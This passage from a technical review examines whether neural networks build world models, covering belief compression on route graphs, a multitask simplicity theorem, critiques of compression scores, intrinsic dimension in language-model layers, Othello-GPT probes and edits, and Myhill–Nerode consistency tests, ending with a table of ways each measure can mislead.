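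If a model tracks its position and goal, its activity should be similar whenever these are the same, whatever route it took to get there. Zhong and colleagues call this belief compression. They measured it by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns of activity point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. They compared routes that had the same goal and reached the same position at the next step with three control groups:

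| Pairs of routes | Random, K = 1 | Random, K = 4 | Streets, K = 1 | Streets, K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same goal, same position | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Same goal, different position | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Different goal, same position | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Different goal, different position | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

On the street graph, the result is what we would expect from a better model of the state. Similarity rose by 0.10 for routes that shared both goal and position, and by at most 0.03 in the control groups. On the random graph, similarity rose by 0.15 for routes that shared both, but by 0.19 for routes that shared only the goal. Zhong and colleagues describe the increases in the control groups as minor, but that description does not fit the 0.19 increase. Some of the compression on the random graph reduced the differences between positions that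 the model needed to distinguish.

Illegal moves also became more likely with longer horizons. Their total probability rose from 0.5% with K = 1 to 1.5% with K = 4 on the random graph, and from 0.2% to 1.1% on the street graph. At the random-graph rates, a model that sampled ten moves in a row would have about a 95% chance of making only legal moves with K = 1, and 86% with K = 4.

Zhong and colleagues attribute these errors to how longer predictions share training signals, and illustrate this with two routes, A → C → E and B → D → E. A small linear model trained only to predict the next step learned the transitions it had seen. When it was also trained to predict two steps ahead, it strengthened the transition from A to D, which never occurs in the data. D leads to E, so moving from A to D helps the model predict that E comes two steps after A.

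Their remedy trains the model's prediction for each later step to match the activity the model reaches when it follows the true route. The predictions then have to be consistent with the steps in between. With K = 4, this lowered the probability of the illegal shortcuts they tested on the random graph from 10.4 to 6.3 in 100,000, which was still more than twice the probability for the model trained on one move at a time.

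They also trained larger models on taxi routes in Manhattan. Some of their measures test whether a model treats routes as the map requires. Compression precision is how often a continuation generated after one route gets a probability above 1% after another route to the same place with the same goal. Distinction precision applies to two routes that end in different places or have different goals. It is how often a continuation that the model accepts after only one of them is also valid on the map after only that one.

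| Measure | 1 token | 8 tokens | 8 tokens with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid routes | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| Similarity, same position and goal | 0.693 | 0.820 | 0.851 |
| Compression precision | 0.108 | 0.114 | 0.143 |
| Distinction precision | 0.357 | 0.293 | 0.285 |
| Valid routes after random detours | 0.692 | 0.716 | 0.733 |

A perfect model of the streets would score 1 on every measure. The transformers almost always produced valid routes, but their predictions about which continuations were possible were far from consistent. Predicting eight tokens made their activity much more similar in equivalent situations, but it did not improve compression precision much and made their distinctions less accurate. Greater similarity therefore did not reliably indicate a better model of the map.

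These results are compatible with those of Ratzon and Barak, because eight moves is a short horizon for a city the size of Manhattan, and a transformer can reread the earlier moves instead of storing its current position in a single internal state. But the results show that a longer horizon can compress a network's activity before it produces a reliable model of the world.

### Many tasks and a preference for simple functions

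*When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) gives a theorem about when a network biased toward simple functions will recover the hidden variables that determine its observations. The theorem assumes d hidden variables, each equal to −1 or 1. Any function of such variables can be written as a weighted sum of products of them, and its degree is the number of variables in the longest product. For instance, z₁ has degree 1, and z₁z₂, which is 1 when the two variables agree and −1 when they differ, has degree 2. The paper's ideal learner selects the solution with the lowest total degree.

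For a single task, this learner gains nothing by first recovering the hidden variables, because computing the answer directly from the observations is never more complex. With many tasks, it can recover the variables once and use them for every task. This becomes worthwhile when the total reduction in complexity across tasks exceeds d².

Many tasks alone still do not determine which representation the learner finds. Suppose there are two hidden variables, and the learner could store either the variables themselves or z₁ together with the product z₁z₂. Both representations contain the same information, but they make different tasks easy:

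| Task | Degree using z₁ and z₂ | Degree using z₁ and z₁z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Report z₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Report z₂ | 1 | 2 |
| Report whether they agree | 2 | 1 |

If all possible tasks are equally common, the two representations tie, and Zhang, Chen and Chen prove a similar tie for any number of variables. The tie breaks if tasks that are simple in terms of the true variables are more common. In that case, as the number of tasks grows without limit, the learner recovers every hidden variable, though possibly in a different order or with reversed signs.

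The theorem makes strong assumptions:

- The observations determine the hidden variables exactly, and every combination of hidden values can occur.
- The learner finds the solution with the lowest possible total degree, which ordinary training may not do.
- Some tasks depend on only one hidden variable. Zhang, Chen and Chen believe that this condition is unnecessary in many cases, but have not proved it.
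- The representation consists of exactly d two-valued variables, the same number as the hidden state.

The theorem explains why a compact representation might contain the true variables rather than a mixture of them. It cannot explain why a representation becomes compact, because the last assumption makes it compact from the start. "True" also has a limited meaning here, because the theorem measures the simplicity of tasks in terms of the hidden variables. In effect, the learner recovers whichever variables make its usual tasks simplest.

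The result also depends on the network's architecture. Zhang, Chen and Chen prove that a network can recover a scrambled version of the variables if the functions that are simple for its architecture differ from those that are simple in the tasks. For example, a ReLU network can closely approximate a parabola within its training range by joining short straight segments, but outside that range it continues in a straight line.

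When Zhang, Chen and Chen replaced half of their networks' ReLUs with units that output either x or x², the networks extrapolated polynomials much better. A similar change to a transformer that predicted the motion of simulated objects lowered its error on unfamiliar speeds and sizes, even though both versions had almost no training error. Both demonstrations were small and measured extrapolation without checking whether the networks had recovered the hidden variables.

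Ratzon and Barak use this theorem to interpret their results. Each action is a separate prediction task about the same state, so raising the horizon from 1 to 25 increases the number of tasks from 3 to 51. On a line of 100 states, the number of state-action combinations to fit grows from 298 to 4,450. Memorising more combinations requires a more complicated solution, but the rule s + a stays the same. This is an analogy, because the theorem does not cover their networks, but it plausibly explains why a longer horizon would favour the rule.

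### When compression and modelling emerge together

In Ratzon and Barak's networks, compression and modelling emerge together. Lengthening the prediction horizon makes the activity compact and arranges it according to the hidden state. The horizon must be long relative to the environment, though perhaps not too long, and the network must be biased toward using few directions, as deep linear networks are. The evidence comes from comparing trained networks, so it does not show whether compression and modelling develop at the same time during training.

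The world must also have a structure that a few directions can express. If each action rearranged the 100 states at random instead of shifting them along the ring, a longer horizon would still give the network more tasks, but the least-squares matrix would average over unrelated states, and no slow wave would stand out. The matrix's effective dimension, calculated from squared strengths, would fall only from about 59 to about 48 as the number of actions rose from 3 to 51. When the actions shift the states in order, it falls from 47 to 3.6.

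In the least-squares account, most of the compression comes from the order in the world rather than the number of tasks. Ratzon and Barak do not report training networks on randomly rearranged states. That experiment, the counterpart of Rajpal and Goodman's scrambled targets, would show whether trained networks' representations also stay spread out when there is no simple map to find.

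## When a compression score says little about the internal model

We know the hidden variable in Ratzon and Barak's line of states, so we can check whether compact activity follows it. No complete check of this kind is possible for large language models, and some researchers judge a model's capability by a compression score alone. *Compression Hacking* (Zang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) argues that a common compression score depends heavily on directions in which the activity hardly varies.

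### A score that shrinking noise can raise

The score uses the variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on of a layer's activity along perpendicular directions:

C = −½ (ln λ₁ + ln λ₂ + …)

Apart from a constant, this is the negative entropy of a Gaussian with these variances, so a higher score means the activity fills a smaller volume. Because the formula takes logarithms, dividing a direction's variance by 100 raises the score by 2.3, whether that direction is the strongest in the layer or the weakest.

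Suppose a layer has two directions, with variances of 1 and 0.01. Its compression score is 2.3. If the second variance shrinks to 0.0001, the score doubles to 4.6. The leading direction has not changed, though, and it may carry everything the network uses. The participation ratio falls only from 1.02 to 1.0002.

Zang and colleagues call this effect compression hacking. In four language models they examined closely, the largest variances fell off quickly and a long tail of directions had tiny, nearly equal variances, which inflated the score. Models with higher scores also had a larger ratio of the largest variance to the smallest.

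Some of that tail may come from the calculation rather than the network. Zang and colleagues compute the score for each prompt separately and then average. A prompt of 200 tokens gives 200 activity vectors, which span at most 199 directions once their mean is subtracted. In a layer of 4,096 units, at least 3,897 variances are therefore zero. Since zero has no logarithm, the method adds a small constant α to every variance, and each zero-variance direction contributes −½ ln α to the score. A wider layer has more directions with zero variance and so gets a higher score, even if its activity is no more compact.

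This may help explain why the score follows model size so closely. Across 18 models, its rank correlation with size was 0.935, but its correlation with ability was only 0.445 (the paper also gives 0.482). Ability here means the average result on six benchmarks of factual accuracy, reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge.

The models came from three families of six: OPT, LLaMA 3 and Qwen2.5. Within each family, the plain score correlated strongly with ability, from 0.829 to 1.000. Larger models in a family are usually better, so almost any measure that tracks size would do well there. The score fails across families, because a small recent model can outperform a large old one.

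### What the corrected scores reward

Zang and colleagues propose three corrections, all of which raise the correlation with ability across the 18 models:

| Score | How it changes the calculation | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | 0.445 |
| Spectral entropy | Weights each logarithm by its variance: −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ | 0.917 |
| Semantic variation | Divides the ratio of largest to smallest variance by the plain score | 0.926 |
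| Smoothed | Replaces each variance with 10% of itself plus 90% of the largest | 0.965 |

In the two-direction example, smoothing changes the scores from 2.3 and 4.6 to 0.052 and 0.053, so shrinking the noise no longer affects the score much.

But these correlations do not mean that more capable models are more compact, because two of the corrected scores tend to rise as activity spreads across more dimensions. When the variances add up to 1, spectral entropy is the logarithm of RankMe, the measure of effective dimensions used in the studies of training phases. The smoothed score also tends to rise with spread. Smoothing brings every variance within 10% of the largest, so for a layer of D units the score is close to −(D/2) ln λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest variance. In a layer of 1,000 units with a total variance of 1, the score is about 400 if λ₁ is 0.5 and about 1,200 if λ₁ is 0.1.

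At face value, the results suggest that the more capable models spread their activity more evenly over the stronger directions. This is hard to reconcile with the positive correlation of 0.701 between ability and the ratio of largest to smallest variance, since Zang and colleagues regard a high ratio as a sign of distorted representations.

High correlations are also fairly easy to reach with this sample. OPT dates from 2022 and is the oldest of the three families. If its six models were also the six weakest, a score that only separated OPT from the other two families would have a correlation of about 0.82 with ability. Within families, spectral entropy did worse than the plain score, with correlations from 0.657 to 0.829. The smoothed score did at least as well as the plain one in every family, so it is the most convincing of the three as a predictor of benchmark results, though it does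 not measure compression in the ordinary sense.

### Expansion in the middle layers

A network can also expand and compress its activity from layer to layer while it processes a single input. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, measured the intrinsic dimension of each layer in 28 language models as they answered multiple-choice questions.

One of their methods uses the distances between neighbouring points. For each point, it divides the distance to the second-nearest neighbour by the distance to the nearest. If the points lie on a set of d dimensions and are evenly spread over short distances, the ratio μ satisfies

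P(μ > x) = x^(−d)

The method estimates the dimension d from the ratio of each point's distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours. The median ratio is 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a curve, 1.41 on a surface and 1.07 in ten dimensions, so in a space with many dimensions the two neighbours are almost equally far away. A newer version, GRIDE, compares more distant neighbours to reduce the effect of noise.

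Each layer of a transformer adds a contribution to a running total. Joshi and colleagues found that the dimension of these contributions typically rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and fell towards the output. Most estimates were between 5 and 37, in layers with 768 to 4,096 units. When they tried to read answers directly from the running total at each layer, accuracy on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, rose most sharply just after the peak in dimension.

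The compression in the final layers may have little to do with the subject of the question. Joshi and colleagues measured activity at the last token of the prompt, where the model only has to choose an answer such as A or B. The final layers could therefore be compact because there are few possible answers, regardless of what the earlier layers represent.

In the LLaMA family, models with more compact (lower-dimensional) final-layer representations tended to be more accurate. But this relationship varied widely in strength between datasets, and it disappeared when Joshi and colleagues considered all the models that beat the baseline accuracy. They call final-layer dimension a very weak indicator of how well a model generalises.

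Rich content may go with expansion rather than compression. Earlier studies linked peaks in intrinsic dimension to the first appearance of abstract information about grammar and meaning. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) used this idea to interpret a brain-imaging experiment. They scanned eight people looking at 906 photographs, gave language models captions of the same photographs, and fitted linear regressions to predict the brain activity from each layer's representation of the captions. The scans covered visual areas that respond selectively to faces, bodies and places.

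In the two models that predicted brain activity best, the most useful layers came immediately after the last stretch of high intrinsic dimension, so they were neither the most expanded nor the most compact. Bavaresco and colleagues did not test what information appears at the peak, so its link to abstract meaning rests on the earlier work. The pattern changed when they tested whether photographs with similar brain activity also had similar captions. In that comparison, the best match for place-selective areas was much nearer the output.

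Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested meaning more directly. They gave language models sets of three sentences, such as these:

- A red car is parked beside a blue bus.
- Next to a blue bus stands a red car.
- A blue car is parked beside a red bus.

The first two mean the same thing, but the first and third share more wording. A layer passes if its representations of the first two are closer to each other than either is to the third.

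Rizwan and colleagues measured compression with prompt entropy, which is low when the activity for the tokens of one prompt varies along few directions. In most of the models, it fell towards the middle layers and then rose again. The layers around the lowest point, between 40% and 60% of the way through the network, were poor at recognising meaning, and it was also hard to identify from them the word the model had just received. Recognition of meaning improved in later layers, as entropy rose. They write that "the model is maximally compressed but not maximally meaningful". An earlier study had proposed that the low-entropy middle layers hold the best representations.

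However, compression may not be what weakens those layers. Rizwan and colleagues found a similar dip in a model whose entropy stayed roughly constant throughout. Some tests of meaning, such as sorting texts into clusters, showed no dip.

The middle layers look expanded in one set of studies and compressed in the other because intrinsic dimension and prompt entropy measure different kinds of variation. In these studies, intrinsic dimension measures variation across many texts, using one activity pattern per text, whereas prompt entropy measures variation among the tokens within one text. If every token in a sentence carried the same summary of it, the prompt entropy would be zero, but the summaries of thousands of sentences could still vary in dozens of dimensions.

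### The most compact agent

*Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability* (Hayes, 2026) compares the compactness of small agents' network activity with what that activity reveals about the future. Hayes trained the agents to collect three resources and avoid three threats on a seven-by-seven grid before their energy ran out. The agents received only noisy hints about the nearest resource and threat. Some had ordinary recurrent networks, and others had spiking networks, whose units build up a charge and emit a pulse when it reaches a threshold.

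Hayes then fitted a probe to each agent's activity early in an episode to predict whether the agent would finish the task safely and efficiently. The probe's AUC is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. The recurrent agent was the most compact, with 15 directions accounting for 80% of its variance, compared with about 23 to 25 for most spiking agents. Its activity predicted success with an AUC of 0.715, while one of the spiking agents reached 0.802.

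The compact agent nevertheless performed best overall, so compactness in this experiment went with better performance but not with how well early activity predicted success. The comparison of compactness is also uncertain, because the recordings of the spiking agents included charges, pulses and thresholds that the recurrent agent does not have. Including different kinds of variables can change the number of directions needed to describe the recordings, even if the agents represent the same things about their surroundings.

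Predicting success also requires little knowledge of the world. Probes on the agents' internal activity predicted success with an average AUC of 0.760, but the early observations alone reached 0.757. An agent that starts near a resource and far from any threat is more likely to succeed, so an observer could predict success without looking inside the agent. The best predictor, at 0.841, was a fading record of recent observations that Hayes built into the agents' input. The probes were much worse at predicting particular events in the next five steps, with an AUC of 0.602 for reaching a resource and 0.577 for hitting a threat.

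### Reading and editing an Othello board

These compression measures don't use the actual state of the world, so they can't show whether a network represents it. In a board game we know the state exactly, so we can test for it more directly. Work on Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on sequences of Othello moves, shows how much such tests can establish and where researchers still disagree.

The first test is to decode the board from the network's activity and compare the result with a control, such as the same probe on an untrained network. Vafa, Chen and colleagues used this control in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, which studied transformers trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. A linear probe identified the taxi's current intersection in 91% to 99% of cases after training, but only 10% for an untrained transformer, so training made position much easier to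 decode. Probes also succeed on Othello-GPT, but this does not show whether the network uses the board that the probe finds.

An experimenter can investigate this by editing the network's internal representation of the board. In Othello, a player captures a line of the opponent's discs by trapping it between a new disc and another of the player's own. Suppose three adjacent squares in a line are empty, white and black, in that order, and it is black's turn. Black can play on the empty square and capture the white disc. If the experimenter changes the network's activity so that it represents the white disc as black, the move no longer captures anything in that line. If no other line makes the move legal, the network should now give it a much lower probability. The edit should also change whether the network treats other moves as legal, but only those whose legality depends on that disc.

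Predictions this specific are unlikely to come true by accident, but a successful edit can still be misleading. The direction that encodes the disc might overlap with one that directly records which moves are legal. Editing the disc would then change the predicted moves even if the network never computes them from the board. Useful controls would be edits of the same size in random directions and edits to discs that do not affect which moves are legal.

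Krakauer and colleagues raised two independent doubts about Othello-GPT, that the causal evidence is weak and that the network may rely on a bag of heuristics. The network could use a board representation that it assembles from many separate rules, or it could form a compact one that has no effect on its moves. For Krakauer and colleagues, the strongest evidence would be a network that operates directly on its compressed variables and makes better inferences as a result.

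Damaging a network gives weaker evidence of an internal model than editing a particular variable does. When Hayes stopped the spiking agents' units from retaining their charge, the success rate fell by 45 percentage points. This shows that the agents needed some memory, but not that the memory held a model of the grid. Removing information from the sensor that detects a resource underfoot also cut success by 37 points, and that sensor is not a world model. Hiding the energy reading affected what the probes could predict more than how the agents behaved, so decodable information may also matter little to behaviour.

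### Same state, different state

Another approach uses only the network's outputs and tests whether they are consistent with a world that has states. Vafa and colleagues consider worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as a street map or a board game. They first show why checking whether a model's next move is legal is not enough.

In a hypothetical version of Connect Four, players keep dropping discs into seven columns until all are full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 uses no information about the board. But if the columns are 1,000 discs high, its next move is legal in more than 99% of states, because columns are rarely full.

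Vafa and colleagues therefore use two tests based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about systems with a finite number of states. If two histories lead to the same state, the same continuations are possible after both. If they lead to different states, at least one continuation is possible after only one of them, assuming that the description has no redundant states. That continuation may be long. For example, two nearly empty Connect Four boards allow the same moves for hundreds of turns before a column fills up on one of them.

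The compression test concerns histories that reach the same state, and the distinction test concerns histories that reach different states, as with the scores Zhong and colleagues reported for taxi routes. Both tests are necessary because the Connect Four model with equal probabilities treats all histories alike, so it passes the compression test perfectly but never distinguishes between states.

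For the taxi routes, a state is the current intersection and the destination. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths, and random walks. The detour column below shows how often a model still completed a valid route when each turn had a 10% chance of being replaced by another legal turn.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Position probe | Compression test | Distinction test (recall) | Valid routes with detours |
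|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three models seem to have learned the map when judged only by legal turns and position probes, but they differ sharply on the other tests. The model trained on shortest paths found the shortest route for 97% of new trips, yet a few unexpected turns were usually enough to make it fail.

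The training data partly explain the low scores on the distinction test. Recall is the share of truly distinguishing continuations that the model also treats as distinguishing, and some of those continuations include legal turns that no shortest path would take. Even a perfect predictor of shortest paths would reject such turns, which would lower its recall. The compression scores are harder to explain this way, because the shortest route to a destination depends only on the current position, unless two routes tie. But the compression test is strict, because a pair fails if the model accepts even one continuation after one history and rejects it after the other. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted only if every turn in it has a probability above 1%.

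The detours test whether a model can transfer what it has learned to a related task. The model trained on random walks had an advantage because its training data already included many strange turns. It was also trained on 91 million routes, compared with 2.9 million for the shortest-path model, and had about 17 times as many parameters. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the model trained on noisy shortest paths was equally large and did no better than the shortest-path model.

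The same tests gave opposite results for two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on artificially generated games did well on both the compression and distinction tests, and its games stayed almost entirely legal even after forced detours. The one trained on championship games did poorly on both tests and failed at the first detour. The two had scored about equally on legal-move tests and probes. Good players avoid many legal moves, so training on championship games does little to teach a network the consequences of those moves. Whether Othello-GPT has a world model therefore depends partly on which games it learned from.

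A model can also solve a task while treating equivalent situations inconsistently. Vafa and colleagues gave language models logic puzzles about the seating order of three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues, but it scored only 0.21 on the compression test, which used different sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible. The highest score among the eight models tested was 0.53. All eight date from 2024 or earlier, so we can infer little about current models from these scores. But the gap between GPT-4's two results shows why puzzle accuracy alone is weak evidence that a model treats equivalent situations consistently.

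These tests measure only outputs, so they cannot show how a network stores the state. A lookup table that listed the correct continuations of every history would pass both tests. For long routes through Manhattan, such a table would be impossibly large, so a model that passed on new routes would almost certainly be computing something equivalent to its position and destination. That computation need not be compact, because a transformer can attend to the earlier turns again at each step.

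### How each measure can mislead

A good result on any one measure can have a cause other than a world model. For measures of dimension and of information about the input, a good result is a low value, which researchers interpret as strong compression.

| Measure | What it detects | How it can look good without a world model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | How accurate the predicted probabilities are | A lookup table stores an answer for each history |
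| Log-variance score | How small a volume the activity fills | Noise directions shrink, or the layer is wider |
| Participation ratio or RankMe | How many directions share the variance | A narrow layer or neural collapse limits the directions |
| Intrinsic dimension | How many coordinates describe the activity locally | Only a few answers are possible |
| Estimated information about the input | How well the activity identifies the input | Saturated units put different inputs in the same bin |
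| Λ | How little the representation reveals about the network's settings | It rises even with a scrambled target |
| Ψ | How much better a representation predicts its future than single units do | A repeating cycle predicts itself but not the world |
| Probe accuracy | Whether a fact is readable from the activity | The input already reveals the fact, or the network ignores it |
| Damage to a component | Whether the network needs that component | The component is a sensor or a general-purpose memory |
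| Edits to a decoded variable | Whether behaviour changes as the variable predicts | The edit also changes another signal that controls behaviour |
| Transfer to a new task | Whether learning carries over | A generic rule works, or the new task resembles training |
| Compression test | Whether histories with the same state get the same continuations | The model responds identically to every history |
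| Distinction test | Whether the model separates histories with different states | A lookup table has a separate, correct entry for each history |
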